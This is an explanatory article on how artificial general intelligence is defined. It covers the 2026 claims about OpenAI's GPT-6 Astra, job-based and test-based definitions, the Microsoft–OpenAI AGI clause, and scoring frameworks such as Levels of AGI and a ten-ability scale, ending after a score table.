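# What counts as artificial general intelligence: doing a person's job, passing tests, and why achieved capabilities are discounted

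## The dispute and the words it uses

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine with broad ability comparable to a human's. People disagree about what this requires. Some would want to see a machine do a person's job, while others would accept a stated level on a set of tests. Some hold that such a machine already exists, and others find the term too loose to be useful. The dispute has practical consequences. OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, names AGI as its goal, and Musser writes in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* that the term has steered trillions of dollars in investment. Some government policies also refer to AGI, although the computer scientist Pei Wang, in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, thinks it is impossible to write a regulation that fits all of its definitions.

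### The claims of 2026

On 3 September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, a model that can use ordinary computer software on a person's behalf. At a briefing for reporters, the company's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believed that OpenAI had reached AGI. Fried (2026) reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* that he left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra As AI Race Intensifies*, which relays a report in The Verge, quotes him as saying "For me personally, I do think we're there". He added that in a few years people might date the creation of AGI to about this time, and perhaps to this model.

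AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), a review by an association of researchers in the field, credits the "we're there" sentence to an interview that Brockman gave before the launch, but the sentence does not occur there. He was more guarded in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*: "in some ways I would say we're into the AGI era now". He added that the model that crosses most people's threshold might be the previous one, Astra or the next.

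Brockman was also speaking for himself. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* notes that OpenAI made no formal claim of AGI in its launch materials. When reporters at the briefing asked whether the company was formally declaring AGI, Brockman replied that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract (an earlier agreement with Microsoft had given it legal effect) and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a New Stack account quoted in Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*. Siegler concluded that AGI had become a marketing term. Days before the launch, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had called it "an irrelevant marketing term", Hindustan Times' *GPT-6 Astra* reports.

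Three days after the release, Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, went further than Brockman and wrote on X that "AGI has arrived" (Revell, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*). According to Diario TI's *Jensen Huang afirma que Astra de OpenAI marca la llegada*, he noted in the same post that OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell units and that another 400,000 processors were on their way. Nvidia sells those processors and OpenAI sells access to the model, so both men had a commercial reason to like the label. That doesn't show they were wrong, but it makes their evidence more important. The AGI Society seems correct in its main finding that neither statement came with a particular definition, a test or a threshold of evidence.

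Brockman came closest to giving a criterion in the interview, where he described people's definitions of AGI as "this blurry thing" and said the real question was whether a system operates as one would expect of a real AI, one that can learn from its user and adapt to what the user needs. This describes a kind of system but sets no threshold for qualifying. He had been a little more definite in the spring of 2026, when, as R&D World reported, he put himself at "70 to 80% there" and expected AGI within a couple of years. He expected an uneven system that could still manage almost any intellectual task a person does at a computer. He did not say in September whether Astra had met that description.

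Huang had made his claim before, in March 2026, on the podcast of Lex Fridman, a computer scientist and interviewer. The Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Jensen Huang* shows that the definition they discussed was Fridman's, though later accounts often credit it to Huang. Fridman proposed, as a "ridiculous definition perhaps", an AI system able to do Huang's job, which he spelled out as starting, growing and running a successful technology company worth more than a billion dollars. Such a system would have to innovate, find customers, sell to them, and manage a team of people and AI agents (programs that pursue a goal through many steps on their own). Fridman asked whether this was five, ten, fifteen or twenty years away. Huang replied, "I think it's now. I think we've achieved AGI."

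Huang was reading the question narrowly, noting that Fridman had said a billion dollars but had not said forever. An agent might create a simple app that a few billion people used for fifty cents, and the business might fold soon after. He said many early internet companies were like this, and most of their websites were no more sophisticated than what an agent could generate in 2026. He offered this only as a possibility and named no company that an agent had built. He also conceded that the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia were "zero percent".

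The concession matters because Fridman's definition began with "do your job" and Huang's job is running Nvidia. In the same conversation, Huang held that AGI had arrived by the wording about a billion dollars and denied that it had by the wording about his job. His March claim is also hard to reconcile with his September one. If AGI existed in March, it did not arrive with a model that OpenAI released half a year later, unless Huang had changed his standard, and he stated no new one.

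Other researchers disputed the September claims at once, for different reasons. Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) reports two of their replies. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the AI institute at the University of New South Wales, said he would be amazed if Astra had matched all human cognitive capabilities, and that he would eat his hat if nobody found trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot. This is a very demanding standard, since one persistent failure at something a child can do would be enough to deny that Astra is AGI. Rebecca Johnson, who works on AI evaluation and governance at the University of Sydney, argued that there is no stable definition or measure by which anyone could judge the claim. By her argument, Brockman's claim is unsupported but could still be true, and a confident denial would be equally unsupported.

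Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the industry's forecasts, replied to Huang on the day of his post. According to Diario TI, Marcus said that Huang had given no definition and too little evidence, and that Astra might meet one or two of the ten criteria he had drawn up with Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher. Two veteran AGI researchers whom Musser interviewed were unconvinced for other reasons. Ben Goertzel had been using Astra and found that it did only things he could do himself, though faster, and that it lacked a creative spark. Joscha Bach thought that a truly intelligent system would not need to take in the entire internet to learn.

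The parties mostly did not contradict one another about what Astra could do. To count a system as AGI, Walsh required every human cognitive ability, Marcus a list of achievements, and Bach efficient learning, while Brockman and Huang did not specify a standard.

### Where the term came from

The phrase "artificial general intelligence" is older than the companies that now use it. Mark Gubrud used it in a 1997 paper on nanotechnology and international security to describe systems that would rival the human brain and could take over industrial or military work that otherwise needs human intelligence. Few people noticed. Around 2002 Shane Legg, who later co-founded the laboratory DeepMind, independently came up with the same phrase and suggested it to Goertzel, who was looking for a book title. Goertzel and others then adopted it as the name of a research programme.

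The founders of artificial intelligence in the 1950s hoped for machines that could think broadly, but by the late 1990s much of the field was working on single tasks. The famous example was IBM's Deep Blue, which defeated the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, told Scientific American that researchers frustrated by this narrowing used "AGI" to get back to the original goal. Joanna Bryson, who was also working in AI at the time, remembers the term as a pejorative that separated researchers doing meaningful work from those who supposedly were not, although some of the narrow projects later helped the whole field advance.

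The meaning has since changed in at least two ways. Early visions of a generally intelligent machine included physical skills. In 1970 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky predicted machines that could read Shakespeare and grease a car. A later proposed test, often credited to Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, required a machine to enter a stranger's home and make a pot of coffee. Robots were slow to master such tasks, and Mitchell recounts that common definitions then dropped the physical world. AGI came to mean mastery of cognitive tasks, and later whatever a person can do at a computer with an internet connection. Brockman's description in the spring of 2026 fits this last meaning, which leaves out the physical skills Minsky included.

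The term "AGI" now implies less physical ability than it once did, but some people have raised the mental standard. Goertzel and his colleagues expected machines to pass the human level eventually, and Goertzel calls that level "an arbitrary point". According to Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, many people now use "AGI" to mean a machine well beyond any human, and some mean a conscious machine.

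### Basic concepts

A *narrow* system, such as Deep Blue, does one kind of thing, while a *general* system can do many kinds, including some that its makers did not train it for. Agüera y Arcas stresses that generality is separate from level of performance. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, whereas the first large language models (programs that learn from large amounts of text to predict the next word) were barely articulate but, in his view, general. Confusing the two causes much misunderstanding, because someone who requires breadth and someone who requires excellence can reach opposite verdicts on the same system.

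A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare AI systems. The one most often named in September was ARC-AGI-3, from the ARC Prize Foundation. It places a system in unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions, and the system has to discover the rules and the goal. A benchmark is *saturated* when the best systems score so high that it no longer separates them. Brockman announced on launch day that ARC-AGI-3 was saturated. The ARC Prize Foundation called Astra's result meaningful progress and said that it was "not claiming that it is AGI".

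A *harness* is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and a way to act during a test. The choice of harness can change a result a great deal. Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with one that let the model keep its own reasoning from one move to the next. Business Standard explains that the model was the same in both runs. Brockman's word "saturated" therefore fits only the higher score, since the lower one leaves plenty of room for a better system to stand out.

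A *task* is one piece of work with an outcome, and a *job* is a changing set of tasks with responsibility for the whole. OpenAI's examples of what Astra can do, which Fried lists, are tasks: drafting a tax return from a wage statement, laying out a circuit board or formatting a legal contract. An accountant drafts tax returns, but also decides what to ask the client, notices when the figures look odd, and answers for the result. Huang drew a related distinction in the March conversation, about a minute after saying that AGI had been achieved. He said that the purpose of a job and the tasks that go into it are "related, not the same".

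The *AI effect* is the tendency to stop regarding a capability as intelligence once a machine has it. Musser recalls that after programs beat humans at chess and Go, the field redrew the boundary between machine and human to keep the two apart.

### Four views and three questions

People who have thought about AGI mostly hold one of four views. Under a *work-based definition*, AGI is a system that can do people's paid work. The best-known example is OpenAI's charter, which describes "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Under a *test-based definition*, AGI is a system that reaches a stated level on a set of tests of ability. Marcus and Brundage, for example, list ten tasks and would take success on eight as strong evidence of generality. The third view is that AGI is already here, a position Agüera y Arcas and the computer scientist Peter Norvig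 took in 2023, well before Astra. The fourth is that the term should be dropped. The psychologist Alison Gopnik told Scientific American that there is no such thing as general intelligence, "artificial or natural". Altman's remark about marketing suggests a similar view, even though his own company's charter relies on the term.

These views can be hard to separate in practice, because a person may define AGI as the ability to do a person's job and then cite a test score as evidence for it. Three questions account for most of the disagreement. One is whether people were justified in dismissing earlier achievements, such as chess, theorem proving and art, once machines had managed them. If they were not, the doubts about Astra may be more of the same habit. If they were, the doubters may have learned something about what those achievements required.

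Another question is whether test results carry over to paid work. People who think they do will read a near-perfect benchmark score as a sign that AI is close to meeting the work-based standard, while those who doubt it will wait for evidence from actual workplaces. A further question is whether completing tasks amounts to automating a job. Huang's answers in March depend on this distinction. He thought an agent could do everything needed to launch a profitable app, but gave a hundred thousand of them no chance of building the company he runs.

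## AGI defined as doing a person's job

*Beyond the Turing Test*, from the blog *Am I Stronger Yet?*, says that the question behind the work-based definition of AGI is whether an AI can "hold down a job", and that this has replaced the older question of whether a machine can think.

One argument for judging machines by whether they can do a person's job is that a job requires many abilities at once. A new bookkeeper has to learn how a particular firm keeps its records, remember in March what a client said in January, judge which odd figures warrant a phone call, and catch her own mistakes before they reach the tax office. A test usually measures one of these abilities for an hour or so, using questions written in advance. A machine could do well on a separate test of each ability and still fail at the job, because the job requires using them all together for months, without prepared questions.

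Much of what a job requires is also specific to one workplace. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel describes a dinner conversation between a biologist and an AI researcher. The biologist said her work had lately involved looking at slides and deciding whether a dot was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. The AI researcher replied that this was a textbook problem and that training a model for it would be easy. Patel thinks this reply missed that laboratories employ people because they can learn how a particular laboratory prepares its slides, and then learn something else the next week, without anyone building a training programme for each task.

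Most people also want to know how AGI will affect work. Employees wonder whether their salaries are safe, and finance ministries wonder about income tax. Both would care about a reasoning score mainly as a clue to those effects. An employer who pays for a machine's work also has less reason than its maker to overstate its ability. But judging a machine by its work is slow, since it can take half a year to find out whether a new worker is any good.

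### From Simon's forecast to the remote worker

The idea of a machine that can do a person's job is nearly as old as AI research. In 1965 Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI, wrote in *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* that within twenty years machines would be capable of "any work a man can do". By 1985 the forecast had plainly failed. Simon's phrase still works as a definition of AGI, and a demanding one, because "any work" includes both laying bricks and auditing accounts.

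Nils Nilsson, another of the field's early researchers, turned the idea into a test in 2005. He wanted to replace the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in written conversation, with what he called the employment test. The Foresight Institute, a non-profit that promotes new technologies, reprinted his explanation of the scoring. The score is the fraction of jobs on a list of human jobs that machines can perform acceptably. If machines could do 300 of 1,500 jobs, for example, they would score 20%.

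In *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence & Cognitive Science*, a lecture at Stanford, Nilsson (2008) took a sample of jobs from America's Job Bank, which had more than 1,500 entries. The sample includes computer programmer, paralegal and geographer, but also dishwasher, roofer's helper, home health aide and marriage counsellor. Nilsson expected colleagues to protest that doing these jobs was far too difficult a test. He answered by asking what they thought human-level AI meant, since humans do all of those things.

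No single human does every job on the list, although humans collectively do. *What is AGI?* (2013), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, concedes that this makes the test a little unfair. It argues that an unusually able person could probably learn nearly any of the jobs, given a lifetime for each, and that a machine with near-perfect memory and no need for sleep could learn them much faster. A high score would then be evidence of an ability to learn, which is closer to what people mean by general intelligence than a large stock of separate skills is.

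The essay also suggests testing machines by drawing up a standard list of important jobs and giving them the vocational exam for each, such as the written and driving exams for a commercial driver's licence. This would be cheaper than hiring the machine, but it loses part of the advantage of the work-based view because an exam is a proxy (an easy measurement that stands in for a hard one). For example, a driver who has just passed still has a lot to learn about the job.

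Nilsson later loosened the test to require only that someone be able to automate a job, whether or not employers had done so. According to MIRI, part of his reason was that many of today's jobs will probably disappear, as buggy whip making did.

OpenAI's charter of April 2018 requires only "most economically valuable work" where Simon had said "any", but it raises the standard from acceptable performance to better than human. The phrase "highly autonomous" rules out a tool that needs a person at every step. "Economically valuable" seems to leave out work that nobody pays for, such as bringing up one's own children.

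A more concrete picture, the "drop-in remote worker", became popular in 2024, when Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, described it in his essay series *Situational Awareness*. A company would take on such an agent much as it does a new employee. The agent would join the company's chat channels, use the same software as everyone else, and work alone on a project for weeks until it was finished. It should be able to do any work a person can do from home at a computer, without the company having to reorganize around it.

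### Patel's argument about learning on the job

In a June 2025 post for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025), Patel doubts that anyone can drop a system into a company in this way unless it can learn after it arrives. By then he had probably spent more than a hundred hours building small tools out of language models to tidy transcripts, choose clips for posting and help him draft essays. These are short tasks with text as input and output, which should suit a language model very well, but he rated the models five out of ten. He was troubled that they did not improve. His human editors had become extremely good because they noticed small things for themselves and thought about what the audience liked.

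Patel argues that most of a worker's usefulness comes from knowing the particular workplace and making small improvements through practice. A language model stores what it has learned in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and ordinary use doesn't change them. It can pick up a user's preferences within one session. After Patel rewrote a few paragraphs of an essay, the model's next suggestions were good, but it had lost what it learned about his preferences by the end of the session. The user can only write longer instructions for next time. Patel compares this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first mistake and giving the next student a page of notes. By this reasoning, a system with this limitation may do many of a worker's tasks, but it cannot take over the worker's position.

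He thought that less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear if AI progress stopped altogether in June 2025. Trenton Bricken, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, had told him that even without further progress, companies could gather enough data on white-collar tasks to automate them within five years.

Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that when a neural network learns something new, the adjustment can suddenly and completely overwrite what it knew before. This problem, called catastrophic forgetting, is one technical reason developers do not simply let a model's weights change as it works. The article also reports that specialists disagreed about how hard the problem was. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, shared Patel's view, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in August 2025 that his company had some evidence that the problem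 was easier than it looked. His colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, objected in a comment under the June post that models and people differ only in degree. He argued that people on the job mostly notice whether something went well or badly and adjust, and that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, could do much the same. In his view, models are worse at judging their own results and need far more examples, but both weaknesses were shrinking. He also doubted that learning was the main obstacle in most jobs. In programming, the models of mid-2025 fell short of a human given three hours, which he blamed on confusion and poor handling of many-step work. This is a good objection to treating Patel's podcast as typical, but it barely addresses Patel's claim about long employment, because a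 worker can't learn much about an employer in three hours.

Others replied that a model might not need to change its weights if it could keep six months of experience in its context window, the text it can take into account at one time. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel answered that a growing record of everything the model has seen becomes unmanageable, whereas people compress their experience, which helps them generalise. He added that nobody can rehearse a business start-up or an election campaign a thousand times in a simulator, so a machine would have to learn such work from a small amount of real experience.

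Patel has since revised his dates but kept the requirement. In June 2025 he gave even odds that by 2032 an AI would learn any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a human. That December he thought human-level learning on the job might take another five to ten years. He also called it "super implausible" that automated researchers without the learning abilities of a child would find the missing method. By 13 November 2026, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel 2026), he expected automated AI research to bring AI level with the best human experts in every field by 2030, and plausibly in 2027. He changed his mind because AI had begun to solve open problems in mathematics so quickly. He thinks AI research resembles that kind of mathematics because it too has many clear measures of success.

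Eleven days later, in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) answered a reader who doubted that he had a real job. He still described GPT-6 as narrow, saying that it could solve Millennium Prize problems, which are famous hard questions in mathematics, "but it can't be my video editor". He expects its successors to overcome this limitation by improving AI itself. His standard for AGI is therefore the same as in 2025, and by that standard GPT-6 falls short. The evidence for that verdict is weaker than the argument behind it, because it consists of one employer's opinion about one job.

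### What a definition has to settle

A work-based definition can settle or leave open several points, including whether the system must learn on the job. *AGI*, a briefing from METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, is more specific than most. It reserves the term for AI that can take over nearly all non-physical work, do it as well as an expert, and complete complicated projects lasting months. In December 2025, Patel defined AGI as a system that could completely automate 95% of knowledge-work jobs.

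| Definition | How much work | Physical work | Standard | Supervision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simon, 1965 | Any | Included | What a person can do | Not stated |
| Nilsson, 2005 | A fraction of a job list | Included | Acceptable | Not stated |
| OpenAI's charter, 2018 | Most, if economically valuable | Not stated | Better than humans | "Highly autonomous" |
| Drop-in remote worker, 2024 | What a remote employee does | Excluded | A capable employee | Works alone for weeks |
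| METR | The vast majority | Excluded | Expert | Not stated |
| Patel, December 2025 | 95% of knowledge-work jobs | Excluded | Complete automation | None |

Whether a machine can do "most" work depends on how the work is counted. Suppose 100 people work in an economy, 70 of them earning 1 unit each and 30 earning 5 units each, so that total pay is 220 units. A machine that can do the work of the 30 higher earners fails by headcount, because it can do only 30% of the jobs, but passes by value, because those jobs account for 150 of the 220 units, or 68%. Nilsson's fraction counts differently again, giving each job title on his list the same weight. A machine that could replace every geographer would gain as much as one that could replace every retail salesperson, although there are far more salespeople.

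None of the six definitions specifies what the system may cost. A system that did a lawyer's work better than the lawyer, but at ten times the fee, would outperform a human without replacing anyone. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, describes the opposite case, in which machines replace every hairdresser by giving slightly worse but very cheap haircuts. If a definition requires equal quality, machines could take over all human work without ever reaching human level. A definition that requires only that customers prefer the machine's product at the machine's price is too weak, since power looms met that condition for cloth two centuries ago. Some surveys of AI researchers address this by requiring machines to be both better and cheaper than workers.

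The time people spend supervising a machine also reduces how much work it saves. If a person takes an hour to write a report and fifty minutes to check the machine's version, the machine has saved ten minutes, however good its prose. Under a definition that ignores checking, it would count as saving the whole hour.

These choices can produce opposite verdicts on the same system. *Levels of AGI* (2023), a framework from Google DeepMind, has a bottom level called "Emerging AGI" for systems that match unskilled humans across non-physical tasks. According to METR, the chatbots ChatGPT and Gemini are at that level in the framework, but they are not AGI by METR's own definition. Both definitions leave out physical work, so the disagreement comes entirely from the required skill and the length of the projects. The word "emerging" is a hedge, and DeepMind's researchers did not claim that ChatGPT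 could replace skilled staff.

Patel wrote in 2025 that Claude 4 Opus, an Anthropic model, could technically rewrite his transcripts, but that he still hired a human to do it because the model would not learn his preferences. The model would get credit for the transcripts under a standard that counts the pieces of paid work a machine can deliver, but not under one that counts the paid positions it can fill.

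### Togelius's objection

Even if everyone agreed on all these settings, the list of work would still change, partly because of the machines. Julian Togelius, a computer scientist who has written a book on AGI, argues in *On the "economic definition" of AGI* (2024) that this defeats the charter's wording. Once a machine outperforms people at some valuable work, he says, the work stops being so valuable, and people mostly stop doing it and find other things to do that others will pay for. Nobody a thousand years ago could have imagined that so few people would farm, or that some would be software developers and rheumatologists. He finds it "preposterous" to claim that any technology would be better than people at work they had invented in response to that technology.

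For example, suppose today's work consists of 100 units, each worth 1. Machines take over 60 of them, and competition cuts the price of that work by 90%. People keep the other 40 units and invent 54 units of new work, also worth 1 each.

| | Value before | Value after |
|---|---|---|
| Work that machines take over (60 units) | 60 | 6 |
| Old work that people keep (40 units) | 40 | 40 |
| New human work (54 units) | 0 | 54 |
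| Total | 100 | 100 |

Machines do 60% of the old basket of work, which is enough to count as "most". They do 6% of the new basket by value, although their abilities are the same in both calculations.

The fall in price lowers the machines' share more than the new work does. With no new work, their share would be 6 out of 46, or 13%, and the 54 new units lower it to 6%. The share also depends on how much more people buy when the price falls. If they bought ten times as much of the cheap work, it would be worth 60 again, and the machines' share would be 60 out of 154, about 39%. Togelius's effect is therefore weaker where demand grows quickly, though in this example it still keeps the machines' share below half.

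A definition could avoid this problem by listing the work people did in a particular year, weighting each kind by its pay at the time, and measuring what share of the total machines can now do. In the example, that share is 60%, however prices change afterwards. Nilsson partly avoids the problem by testing whether machines can automate jobs, even if no one has used them to do so. A machine can therefore still get credit for a job that no longer exists.

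A fixed basket has a weakness too, as Togelius's history shows. If the basket held the work of the year 1000, tractors, harvesters and milking machines would have passed long ago, yet nobody calls a tractor generally intelligent. The definition must also require that a single system do the work, or at least be able to learn it. Togelius makes a related point in the other direction. A modern language model taken back to the distant past would have little economic use, because it could not milk the cows or bring in the wheat. Whether a system passes therefore depends on the year from which the basket's work is taken.

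Another measure, which needs no list, is labour's share of income, the part of all income that people earn by working. In the example, if all the income comes from the work in the table, people earn 94 of the 100 units after the change, so labour's share is still 94%. Suppose machines then take over 35 of the 40 old units and 50 of the 54 new ones, at the same low price. People then earn 9 units and the machines' owners earn 14.5, so labour's share falls to 38%. The measure changes greatly only when machines also take over much of the new work.

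Labour's share of income can also mislead. It may fall because landlords or monopolies take more, and a law that requires a human signature could hold it up. It also reflects how employers have used the machines, which may lag years behind what the machines can do. The Foresight Institute draws on the economist David Ricardo for another reason that human employment is a poor guide to machines' ability. Even when machines are better at everything, it usually pays to use them where their lead is greatest and leave other work to people. People might therefore keep working alongside machines that could outperform all of them, though Ricardo's principle does not guarantee wages they could live on.

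This dispute rests on a disagreement about the future. Togelius argues from past machines, which each did a narrow range of things, so people always had other work to move to. Even if human wants are endless, humans may not be the ones to satisfy them. A system that learned new work as quickly as a person does would be able to take up every new occupation too, which is why Patel's requirement bears on Togelius's argument. If no such system is possible, Togelius is right that the target will keep moving. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, is closer to Togelius in AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026). He expects future jobs to be radically different, and sees no laboratory milestone that would suddenly put everyone out of work.

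### The clause between Microsoft and OpenAI

For several years, the definition of AGI affected what Microsoft and OpenAI owed each other. When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in July 2019, OpenAI agreed to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology were to end once AGI arrived. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, traces the arrangement through the companies' public statements in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (2026). He remarks that such a contract needs a more concrete definition than the sentence in OpenAI's charter, which had been on the company's website since 2018.

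In December 2024, the news site The Information reported that under a 2023 agreement, OpenAI would count as having achieved AGI only when it had developed systems that could generate the maximum total profits to which its earliest investors, including Microsoft, were entitled. According to documents OpenAI had given to investors, those profits were about $100 billion.

That figure came from a limit on what investors could receive, and it has little to do with general ability. A narrow product that sold well enough could meet it, while a system able to do any job might miss it if competition kept prices low. Accountants could work with the threshold, although they would have had to estimate what the systems were able to earn as well as what they had earned. In February 2025, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, spoke of a different economic measure, growth in the world economy of 10%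 a year, which METR lists among the definitions.

In October 2025 the companies changed the procedure so that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first. Adding a panel settles who decides, which matters when one party gains from the declaration and the other loses, but it leaves open whether physical work counts and how good the machine must be. In February 2026 the two companies said that the contractual definition and the process remained the same.

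Two months later they dropped the link. OpenAI (2026) announced on 27 April that Microsoft's licence would run through 2032 and would no longer be exclusive. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030 at the same percentage, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", but with a total cap. The announcement does not mention AGI. Willison and The Verge took the phrase about progress to mean that the clause no longer applied, and the news report *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* described it as an apparent reference to the clause. At the launch of Astra, Greg Brockman said that the term AGI no longer triggered anything in a contract, which supports their reading.

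## AGI defined by tests of ability

Whether a system meets a work-based definition of AGI depends on wages, prices and laws as well as on the system itself. People who define AGI by tests want to measure the system alone, so that a recession or a new licensing law doesn't change the result. They fix the tasks and the scoring before anyone knows how a system will do, so that other people can repeat the test and a system can fail it.

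Setting a test in advance can also expose its designers' mistakes. Before the ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, its staff expected that even an AI system able to solve an unfamiliar game might need far more moves than a person. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in September, Astra used fewer moves than the median human player on 96% of the levels. The foundation conceded that its expectation now held only for programs that search by brute force. The test results settled the forecast within six months, which employment statistics rarely do.

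Someone who defines AGI by a test still has to decide which abilities count, how much weight each gets, and what score is enough.

### Universal intelligence

The broadest test that anyone has proposed exists only on paper. In 2007 Shane Legg and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter published a formula for the intelligence of any agent, whether human, animal or machine. The AI writer Benjamin Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, quotes the idea behind it, that intelligence is "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". The formula is:

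Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E

- π is the agent, meaning a rule that chooses the next action from everything the agent has seen so far.
- μ is an environment, such as a game, which responds to each action with an observation and a reward.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could run, with the total reward in each scaled so that it never exceeds 1.
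- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to earn in that environment.
- K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that produces the environment. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight.
- Υ (upsilon) is the agent's score.

Suppose E held only three environments, with shortest programs of 2, 3 and 5 bits. Their weights would be 1/4, 1/8 and 1/32. An agent that earned half the reward in all three would score 0.5 × (0.25 + 0.125 + 0.031), or 0.203. A specialist that earned 90% of the reward in the simplest environment and nothing in the others would score higher, at 0.9 × 0.25, or 0.225. The full sum covers infinitely many environments, and an agent must do well in many of them to get near the top score, but each simple environment still counts for much more than each complex one.

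Researchers can only approximate the full score. To be sure of K(μ), they would have to rule out every shorter program, but some of those programs run forever, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can tell which programs will stop. In 2011 Legg and Joel Veness drew random programs from a very small programming language and averaged the rewards that agents earned in them. The AGI Society lists a related proposal by José Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe, who generate interactive environments by a set procedure and adapt the test to agents of different speeds and levels.

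The score also depends on the programming language used to describe the environments. An environment that takes a thousand bits to describe in one language may take five in another, which gives it enormously more weight. In 2015 Jan Leike and Hutter himself showed that an unlucky choice of language can make a poor agent look good, and they called the measure "entirely subjective".

Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, generalises this problem. He defines an agent's generality as its average performance on tasks drawn from a stated distribution, within stated limits on time, memory and computing. Legg and Hutter's weights are one such distribution, and a school syllabus is another. Majumdar holds that a claim that a system is AGI is undefined, rather than false, if it doesn't specify a distribution. Test-based definitions do well on this point because anyone who writes a test has to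 choose its tasks.

Majumdar also argues that an arbitrarily small change in the distribution of tasks can stop a system from counting as AGI. The risk depends on the kind of change. If scores run from 0 to 1, replacing 1% of the tasks can move the average by at most one percentage point, which matters only for a system close to the pass mark. Rewording every question slightly is riskier, because a system that relied on the old wording could fail every question.

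### The Levels of AGI grid

*Levels of AGI*, a 2023 framework by Meredith Ringel Morris, Legg and other researchers at Google DeepMind, sorts systems by how well they perform and by whether they do one kind of task or many. It classifies ChatGPT as "Emerging AGI".

| Level | Performance | Narrow example | General example in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | Not applicable | Calculator software | Mechanical Turk, where people do the work |
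| 1: Emerging | Equal to an unskilled human or somewhat better | SHRDLU, an early program that moved simulated blocks | ChatGPT |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None |
| 4: Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue | None |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | None |

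The comparison with skilled adults matters because a system could beat the average adult at some tasks with very little ability. Most adults, for example, cannot write a sentence of Finnish. Todd adds that employers do not hire people at random for most jobs.

The grid sets how good a system must be but does not list the tasks. Morris and her colleagues described what a suitable benchmark would need and left building it to later work. They required the stated performance on most cognitive tasks, including metacognitive ones such as learning new skills or knowing when to ask for help. If "most" means more than half, a system that beat 90% of skilled adults at 60 tasks out of 100, and could not attempt the other 40, would count as Expert. If "most" means 95 tasks, the same system would be 35 tasks short.

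Todd writes that a 2025 update of the framework still placed the best systems at Emerging. Earlier in 2026 he agreed, because he thought the best systems were worse than almost all humans at work lasting more than a couple of days, such as organising a contractor to decorate a bathroom, and could not even beat a children's Pokémon game. By July, OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol had beaten Pokémon FireRed using only the screen images, according to the company's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The bathroom example may still hold, but a judgement based on such examples can become outdated within months.

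### Ten abilities and one total

*A Definition of AGI* (2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote it with more than twenty co-authors, including the Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio. The paper takes its list of abilities from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists developed over decades by studying which mental tests people tend to do well or badly on together. Many modern intelligence tests are based on the same theory.

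The definition has ten abilities, each worth up to 10 points, so that 100 is the human level. GPT-5's total of 57 is a plain sum:

| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
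| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

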